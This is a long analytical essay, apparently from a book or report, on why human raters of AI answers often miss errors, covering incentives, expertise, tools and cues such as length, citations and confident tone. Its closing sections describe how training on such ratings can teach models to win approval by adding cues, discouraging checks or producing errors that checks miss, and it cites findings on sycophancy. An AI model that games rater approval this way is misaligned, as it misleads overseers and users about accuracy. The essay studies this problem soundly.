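Raters can be inconsistent without being lazy, because they may have no settled view to report. In PRISM, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot greeted them and offered help. More effort would not have revealed a true score for that greeting.

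Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given exactly the same exchange very different scores. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot, for instance about whether a neutral answer was balanced or evasive. Only four were attributed to problems with the rating process, such as misreading. The researchers based these labels on their reading of the exchanges, so they can't rule out boredom. However, they also found inconsistencies among raters who had passed attention tests.

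An employer who treats all inconsistency as laziness could therefore punish raters for honest uncertainty. But in the tenancy case, a rater who picks Answer A on Monday and Answer B on Friday is probably guessing, and checking would show which answer is right.

### Known answers, attention tests and written reasons

To give raters a reason to be right, employers can mix in items whose answers they already know. Raters who get too many of these wrong lose a bonus or their job. Because raters can't tell which items these are, any wrong verdict could count against them. If one item in 20 has a known answer and an error on it costs the rater $40, a right verdict on any item is worth an average of $2 more than a wrong one.

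That may still be too little. Suppose, as before, that a rater thinks an answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, and that checking costs $1 and finds 80% of errors. Checking pays only if a right verdict is worth about $8.33 more to the rater than a wrong one. If the employer already knows the answer to one item in 20, a wrong verdict on that item would have to cost the rater about $167. With one in five, about $42 would be enough, but the employer would then spend a fifth of its rating budget on questions it can already answer.

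The known items also have to resemble the rest. If their wrong answers contradict themselves or ignore the question, a rater can pass by reading carefully and never open a source. To encourage raters to check court rulings, the employer needs items with errors that raters can find only by reading the ruling, and someone has to check those rulings first. Raters who recognise a repeated item can check that one and skip the others.

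Attention tests are cheaper but show less. A typical one hides an instruction in the text, such as "choose the second answer regardless of its content". This catches raters who click without reading, but not those who read both answers in full and then judge them on style without looking anything up.

Employers can also ask raters to explain their choices. Researchers at Meta did this for Community Alignment, a public dataset of people's preferences between AI answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes 233,319 comparisons from raters in five countries, with written explanations in 44% of the annotations. Employers can therefore collect reasons on a large scale, but this doesn't show that writing them made raters more careful. The project mainly studied differences in values, where raters often have nothing to look up.

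Tetlock's conditions suggest that raters should be told, before they read the answers, that they will have to give reasons. A rater who has already chosen Answer A can easily find something to praise in it. The wording of the request matters too. "Answer A is more complete" is an adequate reply to "Why did you prefer this answer?" but not to "Which passage of the ruling supports your choice?"

### Paying raters to agree

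Known answers are expensive to obtain, so an employer might instead pay raters whenever they agree with each other. This seems reasonable if raters work separately and make different mistakes, because they are then most likely to agree on the correct answer, but it fails when the same cue misleads them all.

Suppose ten raters judge the tenancy pair, and all of them prefer Answer A because it cites the case and is worded confidently. They all earn the bonus because they agree, even though Answer A is wrong. An eleventh rater spends an extra hour reading the ruling, picks Answer B, and loses the bonus for disagreeing with the others.

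We can work out when honesty would pay. Suppose each rater's bonus depends on matching one other rater chosen at random. Raters who don't check follow the cue to Answer A, and each rater who does check has an 80% chance of finding the error. If a fraction p of the others check, a randomly chosen one picks Answer B with probability 0.8p. A rater who has found the error does better by reporting it only if

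$$0.8p > 0.5, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.625$$

If fewer than five in eight of the others check, the rater earns more on average by knowingly choosing the wrong answer.

Paying raters for agreeing with each other gives them no financial incentive to check if nobody else does, and only a weak one if everyone does. Suppose everyone checks and each check catches 80% of errors. A rater who finds an error then has an 80% chance of a match by reporting it and a 20% chance by hiding it, so finding it is worth only 60% of the bonus. With a $10 bonus and a 15% chance of error, a check is worth $1.20 if the employer pays for the right answer, but only 72 cents if it pays for agreement. A rater who values the effort of checking at $1 would check in the first case but not in the second.

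An employer that measures quality by agreement has the same problem even if it pays no bonus. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that when shared working conditions push raters' judgments in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove the bias and tests of agreement don't detect it. They write about stress and offer a hypothesis rather than data, but their argument applies equally to a shared cue. If the employer dismisses raters who often disagree with the majority, it may lose the few who read the rulings.

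## Ability: when willing raters still cannot find the error

A rater with every reason to be right must still be able to find the error. In the checking rule, this ability is d, the chance that a check exposes an error. At least five things affect d, and a rater who lacks only one of them can still approve a wrong answer. The table shows how each gap could affect a rater in the tenancy case, where the appeals court sent the question of repair costs back to the trial judge.

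| What the rater lacks | What the rater does |
|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Reads the decisive passage but doesn't know that "remanded" means sent back |
| Time | Reads the opening summary, sees that the tenant won, and stops |
| Tools | Skims a scanned copy that has no text search and misses the line about repairs |
| Access to the evidence | Finds the ruling behind a paywall and falls back on comparing the two answers |
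| Knowing where to look | Opens the trial judge's earlier ruling, which did make the landlord pay, and picks Answer A |

All five raters want to be right, and all still have to submit a choice. The rater with the wrong ruling is in the worst position, because they made a real check and it left them more confident in the wrong answer.

If a rater has a 90% chance of getting past each of the five obstacles, and the chances are independent, the rater finds the error only 59% of the time. Removing one obstacle may also achieve nothing if another remains, as when a rater has legal training but can't open the ruling.

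### Finding the passage and judging it

Judging a claim seems to be fairly easy once someone has found the right passage. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three people judged claims in AI answers and recorded the passages they relied on. Two more people then judged 50 of the claims using those passages. The original labels and both new sets agreed on 94% of the claims. This agreement doesn't show that the labels were accurate, though, and the trial judge's ruling would probably have led all of these raters to Answer A.

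Finding the passage can be much harder. In *AirQA* (2025), three students with expertise in AI answered 98 questions about AI research papers. They could search the internet but not use chatbots, and had 20 minutes per question. They averaged 57%. All three had trouble identifying the right papers, and two also struggled with the terminology. A rater checking a finished answer can search for the names and phrases in it, which helps, but if the answer cites the wrong paper, the rater may start with that paper.

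In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for their own work and saw several checks fail. Some links led to missing or wrong pages. One participant asked three times for sources and received invented references in a convincing academic format. Others searched a paper for a phrase from the chatbot's answer and found nothing, because the chatbot had reworded the original. A failed search like this leaves a rater unsure whether the claim is false or only paraphrased.

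Even skilled, willing raters can miss errors when they have too little time. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult, human-written questions for testing AI models. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report that the reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields and that one to three of them reviewed each question in the first round. But The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes per question and didn't have to check accuracy in full. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading. Scale AI's own later check put the error rate at 18%. Hurrying may also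 impair judgment, as distraction did in the persuasion experiments, but extra time does little for a rater who is reading the wrong document.

### Experts with a reason to be right

GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions, shows that effort can fail to make up for missing knowledge. Skilled people from other fields worked on the questions for a long time with web access, but still scored far below experts.

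Experts can also fail in their own fields. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, recruited PhD students who had each published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they would be checking. Each student proposed six research questions, AI systems wrote long reports in response, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The students then judged about 40 sampled claims per report, knowing that the claims included hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them.

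About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests. The researchers created most of them by adding an error to a real sentence from a report, for example by swapping cause and effect or dropping an important qualification. The students judged only 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly.

That figure mostly reflects missed errors, because 120 of the 143 test claims contained one. The students got about 87 claims right. Depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they correctly accepted, they caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 errors, or 53% to 73%. These well-qualified and motivated people therefore missed at least a quarter of the planted errors, and perhaps nearly half.

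Faulty test claims don't explain the result. When the researchers later revealed how they had made the claims, the students agreed with the intended verdict 99.3% of the time. Their agreement had also reached 90.9% after several rounds of reviewing AI systems' verdicts and reasons. The students had often failed to find evidence that convinced them once they saw it, although repeated practice with the same claims may have helped too. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those AI systems make themselves.

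Expertise was narrow. In a pilot, specialists in training language models by reinforcement learning were often slower and less accurate when they checked a report about models that retrieve documents, and vice versa. The researchers chose PhD students over faculty members, who were often less familiar with fine details. Similarly, a law degree may be weak evidence that a rater can check a tenancy ruling if they have spent ten years on criminal cases. Attention also faded over long sessions, so even a well-matched expert may do worse on later claims.

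A second expert can help find errors if they work independently. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, describes how experts wrote test questions in medicine and law. Another expert answered each question without seeing the author's answer, and a third reviewed any disagreement. This process corrected the first version about 20% of the time, often because the question was ambiguous or left out a condition.

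In the *DeepFact* pilot, by contrast, second annotators from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Even independent reviewers may miss the same errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when people systematically misjudge a task that is hard to supervise, AI systems trained on their judgments will make errors that later human reviewers are also unlikely to catch.

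Weak checks can reduce accuracy. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. Suppose a rater with the same rates reviews 1,000 answers, 150 of them wrong, and rejects every answer they disagree with. The rater catches 66 errors but rejects 85 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 85% to about 83%. At these rates, checking improves accuracy only when more than about 19% of answers are wrong.

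The experts in *EduPanel* didn't act on all their doubts. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. A rater might likewise suspect an error but leave the score unchanged, and the company would then learn nothing from the suspicion.

### When an automatic checker disagrees

Another way to test raters is to find cases where an automatic fact-checker disagrees with them and have someone settle which was right. Jerry Wei and colleagues did this in 2024 with SAFE, a program that splits an answer into facts, searches Google for each, and judges them from the short extracts in the search results. SAFE was right in most of the disputes they examined. However, the crowd raters were not specialists, and SAFE does poorly on specialised material. It judged only 55.9% of claims correctly in the research reports that Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues used.

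The researchers' own checker reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them. They compared it with human labels on 200 sentences from ExpertQA, a collection of AI answers to questions written by experts. They chose sentences that people had marked as definitely correct or definitely incorrect, and the checker disagreed with 90 of the labels. The researchers set aside 14 of those 90 sentences because they made no checkable claim, then drew 30 at random from the other 76. Experts who saw neither the human label nor the checker's verdict agreed with the checker in 28 of the 30 cases.

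One sentence defined an in-memory database as one that sits entirely in an application's memory and doesn't save data to disk. Many such databases do save data to disk, but the original label was "correct". The definition sounds reasonable to anyone who knows roughly what the term means, so to notice the error, someone would need either fairly detailed knowledge or a reason to look it up.

The 28 to 2 result probably exaggerates the checker's advantage. The experts who settled the disputes could use search engines and AI tools, which may make some of the same mistakes as the checker. The original labels also came without evidence for each sentence, so nobody could see what the first raters had relied on.

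Human labels held up better in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims in which each label comes with sentences from a paper's abstract. The checker disputed only 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these, the quoted evidence didn't support the label. In the other 17, experts preferred the original label in six cases and the checker's verdict in four, and could not settle the remaining seven. Having to point to a sentence may have made the original labellers more careful, but SciFact's claims may also have been easier to judge.

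Professional fact-checkers' verdicts are open to dispute too. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) re-examined 100 cases in which GPT-4 with web search had contradicted the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Two of its authors reviewed the cases and agreed with each other on 60, including 38 in which they decided that GPT-4 was not wrong. PolitiFact was not necessarily wrong in those 38, because some political claims allow more than one defensible verdict.

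### The same raters with better tools

The studies of experts mix several parts of ability. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, came closer to separating them by having the same people rate under different conditions. The team built reward models from existing collections of paired answers, and raters decided which of the recorded preferences to trust. The full instructions required raters to use a search engine for factual claims and to have an AI model run any code. Raters could also consult specialised AI models on mathematics, but had to make the final judgment themselves.

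The researchers gave the raters three similar batches of answer pairs, each with different help, and trained a reward model on each batch. The table shows the models' average scores on a set of standard tests. A model trained without any of these batches scored 71.0.

| What the raters had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
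| The full instructions, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

The gain with tools was eight times the gain without them (3.2 points against 0.4). Before the raters began, models trained on the three batches had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain could be chance, but the largest is unlikely to be. The same people did the rating throughout, so differences in skill between groups can't explain the largest gain either.

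The tools may not account for all of the improvement. The full instructions gave raters tools but also told them when they had to check, so some may have checked only because they had to. The scores are also averages over many kinds of question. Tools probably helped most with facts, mathematics and code, where a search or running a program can show whether an answer is right, but the comparison doesn't separate these from questions of taste.

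Liu and colleagues found that pairs selected by people raised the score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 points for pairs selected by AI models alone. Giving the AI models examples of similar pairs that people had judged improved their result by 0.9 points. The researchers suggest that their AI judges may have been too weak. Today's models are much stronger, so the gap may have narrowed or reversed since 2025.

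### When knowledge leads to fewer checks

Knowledge makes a check more likely to succeed, but it can also make one seem unnecessary. As before, a right verdict earns $10 and a check costs $1. A layperson who is 85% sure of Answer A, and would find an error 80% of the time, opens the ruling because the check is worth $1.20. A housing lawyer would find the error 90% of the time, but knows that courts often make landlords pay for repairs, so Answer A seems only 5% likely to be wrong. The lawyer doesn't open the ruling because the check is worth only 45 cents.

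The lawyer's confidence is reasonable if it comes from remembering this case, but not if it comes from knowing how such cases usually end. Experts may therefore be more likely to miss a wrong answer that fits the usual pattern than one that sounds odd.

Visani Scozzi and colleagues found that knowing a topic sometimes led people to check a chatbot's answer and sometimes led them to accept it. Two researchers who knew their sources well suspected that a chatbot had credited claims to the wrong people, and went to check. Another recognised a concept and the scholar associated with it, accepted the suggestion, and left any further reading for later. Newcomers to a topic often didn't check at all, and one admitted accepting information if it sounded plausible. The study had only 16 participants and didn't count missed errors, so it can't show whether experts check less overall. It probably also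 missed many quick decisions not to check, since it relied on participants thinking aloud.

Success can have a similar effect. One participant had received inaccurate quotations from a chatbot before, so she looked up a new quotation in the original paper. She found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, counted it as correct, and didn't check the next two quotations.

Knowledge can also bias a check that someone does make. *Working Knowledge, Cognitive Processing, and Attitudes* (Biek, Wood and Chaiken, 1996) examined how bias relates to what people know about an issue. Under the heuristic-systematic model, this bias could arise when people want to defend a view, since those who know more can think of more objections to evidence they dislike. A rater who knows housing law and sides strongly with tenants could read an unclear sentence in the ruling as an order to pay,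 and support that reading with real legal principles. A less knowledgeable rater with the same sympathies would have fewer arguments for it. Nobody has tested this prediction on people rating AI answers, and it depends on the rater caring who wins. An equally expert rater with no stake in the outcome should be better at reading the ruling than someone who knows less.

### Raters who don't know what they missed

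A rater who knows they can't check an answer can skip it, ask for help or report a guess. A rater who doesn't know this will probably feel confident and stop. Suppose a rater thinks Answer A has a 15% chance of being wrong, reads the ruling and notices no problem. With q as the chance of error before the check, the chance that the answer is still wrong is

$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d) + (1-q)}$$

A rater who believes they would spot 80% of errors should now be about 97% sure of Answer A. But if legal language confuses them and they would spot only 30%, they should be 89% sure. If their sufficiency threshold is 95%, they stop because they believe they have checked enough. With an accurate view of their own ability, they would have known to keep checking or ask a lawyer.

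The evidence suggests that people are often confident in judgments that are wrong. The PhD students in *DeepFact* reported high confidence in their first round of judgments, but got only 60.8% of the hidden tests right. The disputed ExpertQA labels were all marked "definitely", so a rule that trusted labels whenever people felt sure would have kept them all.

People do have some sense of their limits. The experts who reviewed SciFact declined to settle seven of 17 disputes because they weren't confident enough. In *VeriTrail* (2025), freelancers hired through Upwork checked claims against sets of news articles. They agreed with each other less on claims they had said they were uncertain about, so their doubts helped identify difficult or ambiguous cases.

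An employer could use this by letting raters mark a choice as a guess. In the tenancy case, the rater who couldn't get past the paywall would have a reason to mark their choice that way, but the rater who read the trial judge's ruling by mistake would still mark Answer A as checked.

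## What raters go by when they do not check

A rater who skips the check, or tries one and fails, still has to choose an answer. In the tenancy case, they might pick the one that is longer, cites the ruling, sounds more confident, or fits what they already believe about landlords. This isn't always careless, because some cues tend to accompany correct answers.

### When a cue is worth following

Psychologists define a cue's validity as the share of cases in which it points to the right option. Suppose a rater sees many pairs of answers in which only one answer is right and only one has a citation. If the cited answer is right 90% of the time, the rater can always pick it and be right just as often without checking anything. The check from the earlier examples costs $1 but would be worth only 80 cents here, so the rater does better to follow the cue. If the cited answer were right only 70%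 of the time, the check would be worth $2.40, more than it costs.

A cue's validity depends on which answers the rater is comparing. When one answer comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one, the more detailed answer may well be the strong model's. Two drafts from the same model will probably be about equally polished, so a small difference in detail may mean little. A cue can also become less valid over time, because training on ratings teaches models to produce whatever cues raters reward. Raters seldom learn which answers were right, so they could easily keep trusting a cue that is no longer valid.

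People also like some features for reasons unrelated to truth. For example, someone who asks for holiday ideas may sensibly prefer the longer list. To show that people rely on a cue instead of checking, researchers would have to ask them which answers are correct, know the correct answers themselves, and record whether the cue made people look things up less often.

### Length and detail

Chaiken and Ledgerwood's list of simple rules includes "argument length equals argument strength". *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured something similar in over 12,000 votes cast on Arena in spring 2025. Voters asked their own questions, and most of the models could search the web.

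The researchers added features of the answers, such as length, to the Bradley-Terry formula. The effect of length was 0.334, so an answer one unit longer on their scale would beat an otherwise equal answer about 58% of the time. When the request was for a simple fact, the effect was 0.156, a win rate of about 54%. Voters apparently wanted length mainly where the task called for it. The researchers treat the votes as personal preferences rather than verdicts on correctness, so the results show that people like longer answers but not that they take length as a sign of truth.

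Length is a fair guide to how much an answer covers but a worse guide to whether everything in it is true, because each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. If each claim has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has an 86% chance of containing no errors, and an answer with 15 claims has a 63% chance.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes three raters who judged answers from several chatbots over three rounds. Throughout, they rewarded dense answers with many references, even when the references were weak or irrelevant. One rater faulted an answer for naming only one public health problem at the 2024 Olympics, although the question had asked for one. When the form asked about correctness, raters sometimes commented on depth instead, so the correctness scores could partly reflect how detailed the answers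 were.

The raters were members of the research team and knew the study's purpose. They still missed errors, so being familiar with AI's mistakes doesn't seem to be enough to catch them. Because the study had only three raters and didn't compare long and short versions of the same answer, it can illustrate the habit but not measure it.

### Citations

A citation suggests that someone knowledgeable supports a claim, so a reader can apply the rule "experts know best" without opening the source. This works well if the source exists and supports the claim. Human authors have some reason to make sure it does, since readers may notice if it doesn't. But chatbots can cite a real page that doesn't contain the claim.

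Miroyan and colleagues used an AI model to compare claims in about 800 conversations with the web pages cited for them. Votes for an answer rose with the number of citations that supported its claims (an effect of 0.29) and almost as much with the number of irrelevant citations (0.27). Citations that contradicted a claim had no clear effect.

If most voters had opened the links, supporting citations would probably have earned more votes than irrelevant ones. The pattern therefore suggests that few voters opened them, but the researchers did not analyse who opened which links. Some of the "irrelevant" citations came with claims that differed only slightly from the source, so even a voter who opened the page might have missed the difference. Answers with many citations may also have been better in other ways.

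With the number of citations held constant, voters also favoured answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and marked down those that cited Wikipedia. In one case, an answer about sports news that cited Wikipedia lost to one that cited a news outlet with fresher information. Those voters may have noticed the fresher content rather than the name of the source.

Randomised experiments give better evidence that citations themselves increase trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations found by searching on the answer, while others saw unrelated citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

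Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. In an analysis that allowed for differences between participants, genuine citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. The effect of random citations was small enough that it may have been zero.

The difference between genuine and random citations is puzzling, though, because participants rarely saw the web addresses. Each citation appeared as a number, and the address showed only when they moved the mouse over it, which they did for 193 of 1,976 cited answers (about 10%). Those few answers could account for the whole gap only if random citations lowered trust by nearly three points whenever someone looked. But trust in the random-citation answers that people did inspect averaged 7.55, close to the level for answers without citations. Part of the gap may therefore reflect chance differences between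 the groups.

Ding and colleagues counted each time a participant moved the mouse over a citation as a check. Under the stricter definition, looking at a web address isn't a check, so real checks were probably even rarer. The study is fairly direct evidence that people trust citations they haven't examined. It doesn't show that the citations replaced checks, because participants who saw no citations had nothing to hover over, and nobody recorded whether they looked for evidence elsewhere.

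In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had 4,927 American adults read Google's AI-written answers to nine questions, mostly about public policy. Participants who saw reference links trusted the answers more, and replacing one of the links with a broken, irrelevant or invented one made no detectable difference to their trust. Participants could easily miss one bad link among several, so this is a weaker test than giving them only bad links.

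In two of the nine tasks, Google's own answers already contained invented references, so the researchers left those answers unchanged. Links clearly raised trust in one of these, about government policy on inflation. They did so for only three of the nine topics, so the effect of a citation on trust varies by subject. People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the answers, which suggests that citations prompted some readers to investigate and reassured others.

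### Confident tone

Among people, confidence can be a useful sign of knowledge, because someone who knows they are guessing will often say so. Judging AI answers by confidence works only if the model sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. A model instructed to sound authoritative will sound sure even when it is likely to be wrong.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several chatbots to sound cautious and unsure in some answers and authoritative and persuasive in others. Paid raters then marked factual errors without seeing the instructions, and the researchers carefully judged a sample themselves to estimate the true error rate.

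| Instruction to the chatbot | Answers in which raters found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. If all their marks were correct, they found over half of the errors in cautious answers and roughly one in eleven in assertive ones. Some marks on cautious answers were probably false alarms, which would also be an effect of tone.

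In this sample, confident answers contained more errors than cautious ones. The researchers suggest that this was because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. They judged only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference in true error rates could be due to chance. They may also have applied a stricter standard than the raters, but that wouldn't explain why the raters counted fewer errors as the tone became more assertive.

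This experiment comes closer than the others to showing that raters rely on a cue instead of checking. The instructions told raters to use Wikipedia or Google to look for inaccurate facts. Raters earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically made over £13 an hour, so they usually spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers, which left little time for searching. But Hosking and colleagues did not record searches, so we can't tell whether raters searched less when an answer sounded confident, or searched equally little for all answers and guessed from the tone.

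The chatbots date from 2023, and today's models make fewer and different mistakes, so the exact error rates are out of date. Later work supports the finding about tone. Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which phrases such as "I am sure" raised people's trust, as did longer explanations that were no more accurate.

Signs of doubt can also work as cues. Li and Aral coloured parts of some answers green where Google had found similar content, and orange where it had found conflicting content or none. People trusted the coloured answers less than plain ones, even when both colours appeared. They also clicked less and spent less time on them, so they seem to have discounted the answers rather than investigated them. But these answers had no reference links, so there was little to investigate. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*,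 by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot with only six people, who could open a source and did so more often when the chatbot said it was unsure.

### Fluency and layout

People tend to judge a statement as true when it is easy to take in. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) review psychological research on this tendency and connect it to the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences how people judge separate qualities. They also argue that a phrase from research on product design, "what is beautiful is useful", applies to well-written text.

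Good writing does little to distinguish one AI answer from another, because nearly all of them are well written, though it may once have been a fair sign of a careful author. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, raters found bad grammar or spelling in only about 1% of answers. If about 20% contain factual errors, almost every wrong answer is well written, and a rater who trusts good writing will approve nearly all the wrong answers.

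Hosking and colleagues also found signs of a halo effect. As an attention test, they sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. This did not make the answer's facts any less true, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the question. Raters still marked these answers as factually wrong, and as self-contradictory, more often. Their low opinion of the whole answer seems to have affected how they judged its facts, though some raters may have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question".

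Expert-sounding vocabulary influenced raters' judgments of factual accuracy much less than an assertive tone did. Raters found factual errors in 4.4% of answers when the researchers told the chatbots to use long words and technical terms, compared with 5.1% when the chatbots wrote as if to a child.

The evidence on layout is thinner. Miroyan and colleagues compared two versions of one Google model, with and without web search, on ordinary chat requests. On tasks such as editing a text, voters leaned towards the version without search (p = 0.077). That version often used headings and lists, and the researchers suggest that presentation may have mattered, but the two versions also differed in content. A clean test would show people the same words with and without the headings.

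The halo effect is also a reason to doubt some published claims about AI's accuracy. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine measured the factual correctness or completeness of AI answers by asking people to rate the answers on a scale. If the raters did not check individual facts, part of each score may reflect how well the answer read.

### Agreement with the rater's own view

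Raters can also assume that an answer is probably right if it matches what they already believe. How well this works depends on how reliable their beliefs are. If a housing lawyer is right about 95% of tenancy questions, and one answer in each pair agrees with the lawyer, choosing that answer will be right 95% of the time. A layperson whose hunches are right half the time would do no better with this rule than by tossing a coin.

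Agreement with the rater's own beliefs can never correct the rater, as length or a citation might, because a mistaken rater who relies on it will prefer the wrong answer.

Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which found that optimising a model for people's preferences can make it agree with the user at the expense of truth. More recent ratings collected by Ding and colleagues offer a hint of this. Participants trusted answers to political questions about 0.3 points more on the ten-point scale than answers to other questions. The researchers suspect that people phrased political questions to suit their existing views and then received answers that matched those views.

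That explanation is plausible but untested, because Ding and colleagues did not measure whether each answer agreed with the person who asked. Hedrih reported experiments that give firmer evidence that beliefs affect how people judge political arguments, but the participants were not judging chatbot answers. To test the explanation in a dispute such as the tenancy case, researchers could first ask raters how they think courts usually rule, then see whether those who expect tenants to win everything are less likely to open the ruling when an answer agrees with them.

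### Search results beside the answer

Some chatbots show search results next to an answer, which could either help people check it or reassure them just by being there. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, used the heuristic-systematic model to predict what would happen in each case. True and false answers should both seem more accurate if people take the presence of search results as a sign of accuracy, but false answers should seem less accurate if people read the results and compare them with the answer.

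In the experiment, 560 American participants each judged nine AI answers to everyday questions. Three answers were true, three contained a subtle falsehood and three a blatant one. For example, the true answer about swallowed gum was that it generally passes through the body. The subtle falsehood was that the gum often blocks the intestines, and the blatant one was that it wraps around the organs and makes people want to tell jokes.

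One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw Google's top three results for each question. A third had to run a search themselves, with the query already typed in, and upload a screenshot of what they found. The table shows how accurate each group thought the answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Type of answer | No results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
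| Subtle falsehood | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Blatant falsehood | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Supplying search results lowered the ratings of false answers and left those of true answers unchanged. A reassuring cue would have raised the ratings of false answers, and general suspicion would have lowered those of true answers too, so people probably read the results and used them to check the answers. The ratings gap between true answers and subtle falsehoods grew from 0.32 points to 0.62 with supplied results, and to 0.74 when people searched for themselves.

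Even with results in front of them, people rated subtle falsehoods above the middle of the scale. Participants who enjoyed thinking (high in need for cognition) rated blatant falsehoods lower than others did, but not subtle ones, although they felt more confident in all their judgments. They may have been motivated to find subtle errors but lacked the ability.

The experiment also made checking unusually easy. The second group had the evidence on the same screen and the third had to search, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have looked for evidence unprompted. Relying on the search results was also fairly safe, because about 91% of them, in both groups, included at least one correct answer. Nahar and colleagues did not test wrong or irrelevant results, which would do the most harm if used as a cue.

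## What training on such ratings rewards

Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment judged a fixed set of answers. In RLHF, the ratings change the answers, so if raters often approve a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common.

### Three ways to raise approval

Suppose a rater checks an answer with probability v, and a check exposes an error with probability d. As in the checking rule, the rater approves every right answer and rejects a wrong one only if they check it and find the error, so

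$$P(\text{rater approves a wrong answer}) = 1 - v \times d$$

If a share e of a model's answers are wrong, raters approve 1 − e × v × d of all its answers. Training can raise the approval rate by making more answers right, which lowers e. It can also lower v, how often raters check, by adding cues that make a check seem unnecessary or by making checks take more effort, for instance by citing a 400-page report without a page number. Or it can lower d, how often a check finds the error, by producing errors that checks miss, such as one about a detail that the summary of a court ruling leaves out.

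Suppose 30% of a model's answers are wrong, raters check half of them, and a check finds 80% of errors. The table shows what happens if training halves one of the three quantities:

| What training changes | Answers that are wrong | Answers raters approve | Answers that are wrong and approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 88% | 18% |
| Half as many answers are wrong | 15% | 94% | 9% |
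| Raters check half as often | 30% | 94% | 24% |
| Checks find half as many errors | 30% | 94% | 24% |

A company that looks only at approval sees the same improvement in the last three rows, even though the number of approved errors halved in one and rose by a third in the other two.

The change that training produces depends partly on which change is easiest to make. If a model can't work out the answer to a question, training can't do much about e, but it can still teach the model to add a citation or sound confident. Discouraging checks also weakens the reward for accuracy. Raters always approve a right answer, so being right raises approval by v × d, which is 40 percentage points in the first row. If raters check half as often, the increase is only 20 points.

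The reward for accuracy can also differ within a single answer. If raters look up 90% of dates but only 10% of claims about what a source means, and both checks work equally well, then getting a date right earns nine times as much reward as describing the source correctly.

Training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common, whatever the reason for the ratings, so none of this requires a model to intend to deceive anyone. The reward model can make the problem worse because it often can't look anything up. Unless it can recognise the errors that raters caught, it has to predict approval from what is visible in the text.

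### How a cue stops working

Suppose a model gives a citation in 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, perhaps because it cites a source only when it has found one. Raters see pairs with one right and one wrong answer. When only one answer in a pair has a citation, it is right 94% of the time, so raters who choose the cited answer do well without checking.

Training on these choices favours citations. Suppose that after training, the model includes one in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. When only one of the two answers has a citation, that answer is now right just 68% of the time. A rater who still approves any answer with a citation now approves 90% of the wrong ones, up from 20%.

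This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. Citations are vulnerable because a model can add one to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one. A thorough check is more reliable because training cannot make the ruling in the tenancy case support Answer A. But a partial check can fail in the same way as a cue. If raters read only the summary of a ruling, training can produce answers that agree with the summary but are wrong about the rest of the ruling.

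### Training against busy raters

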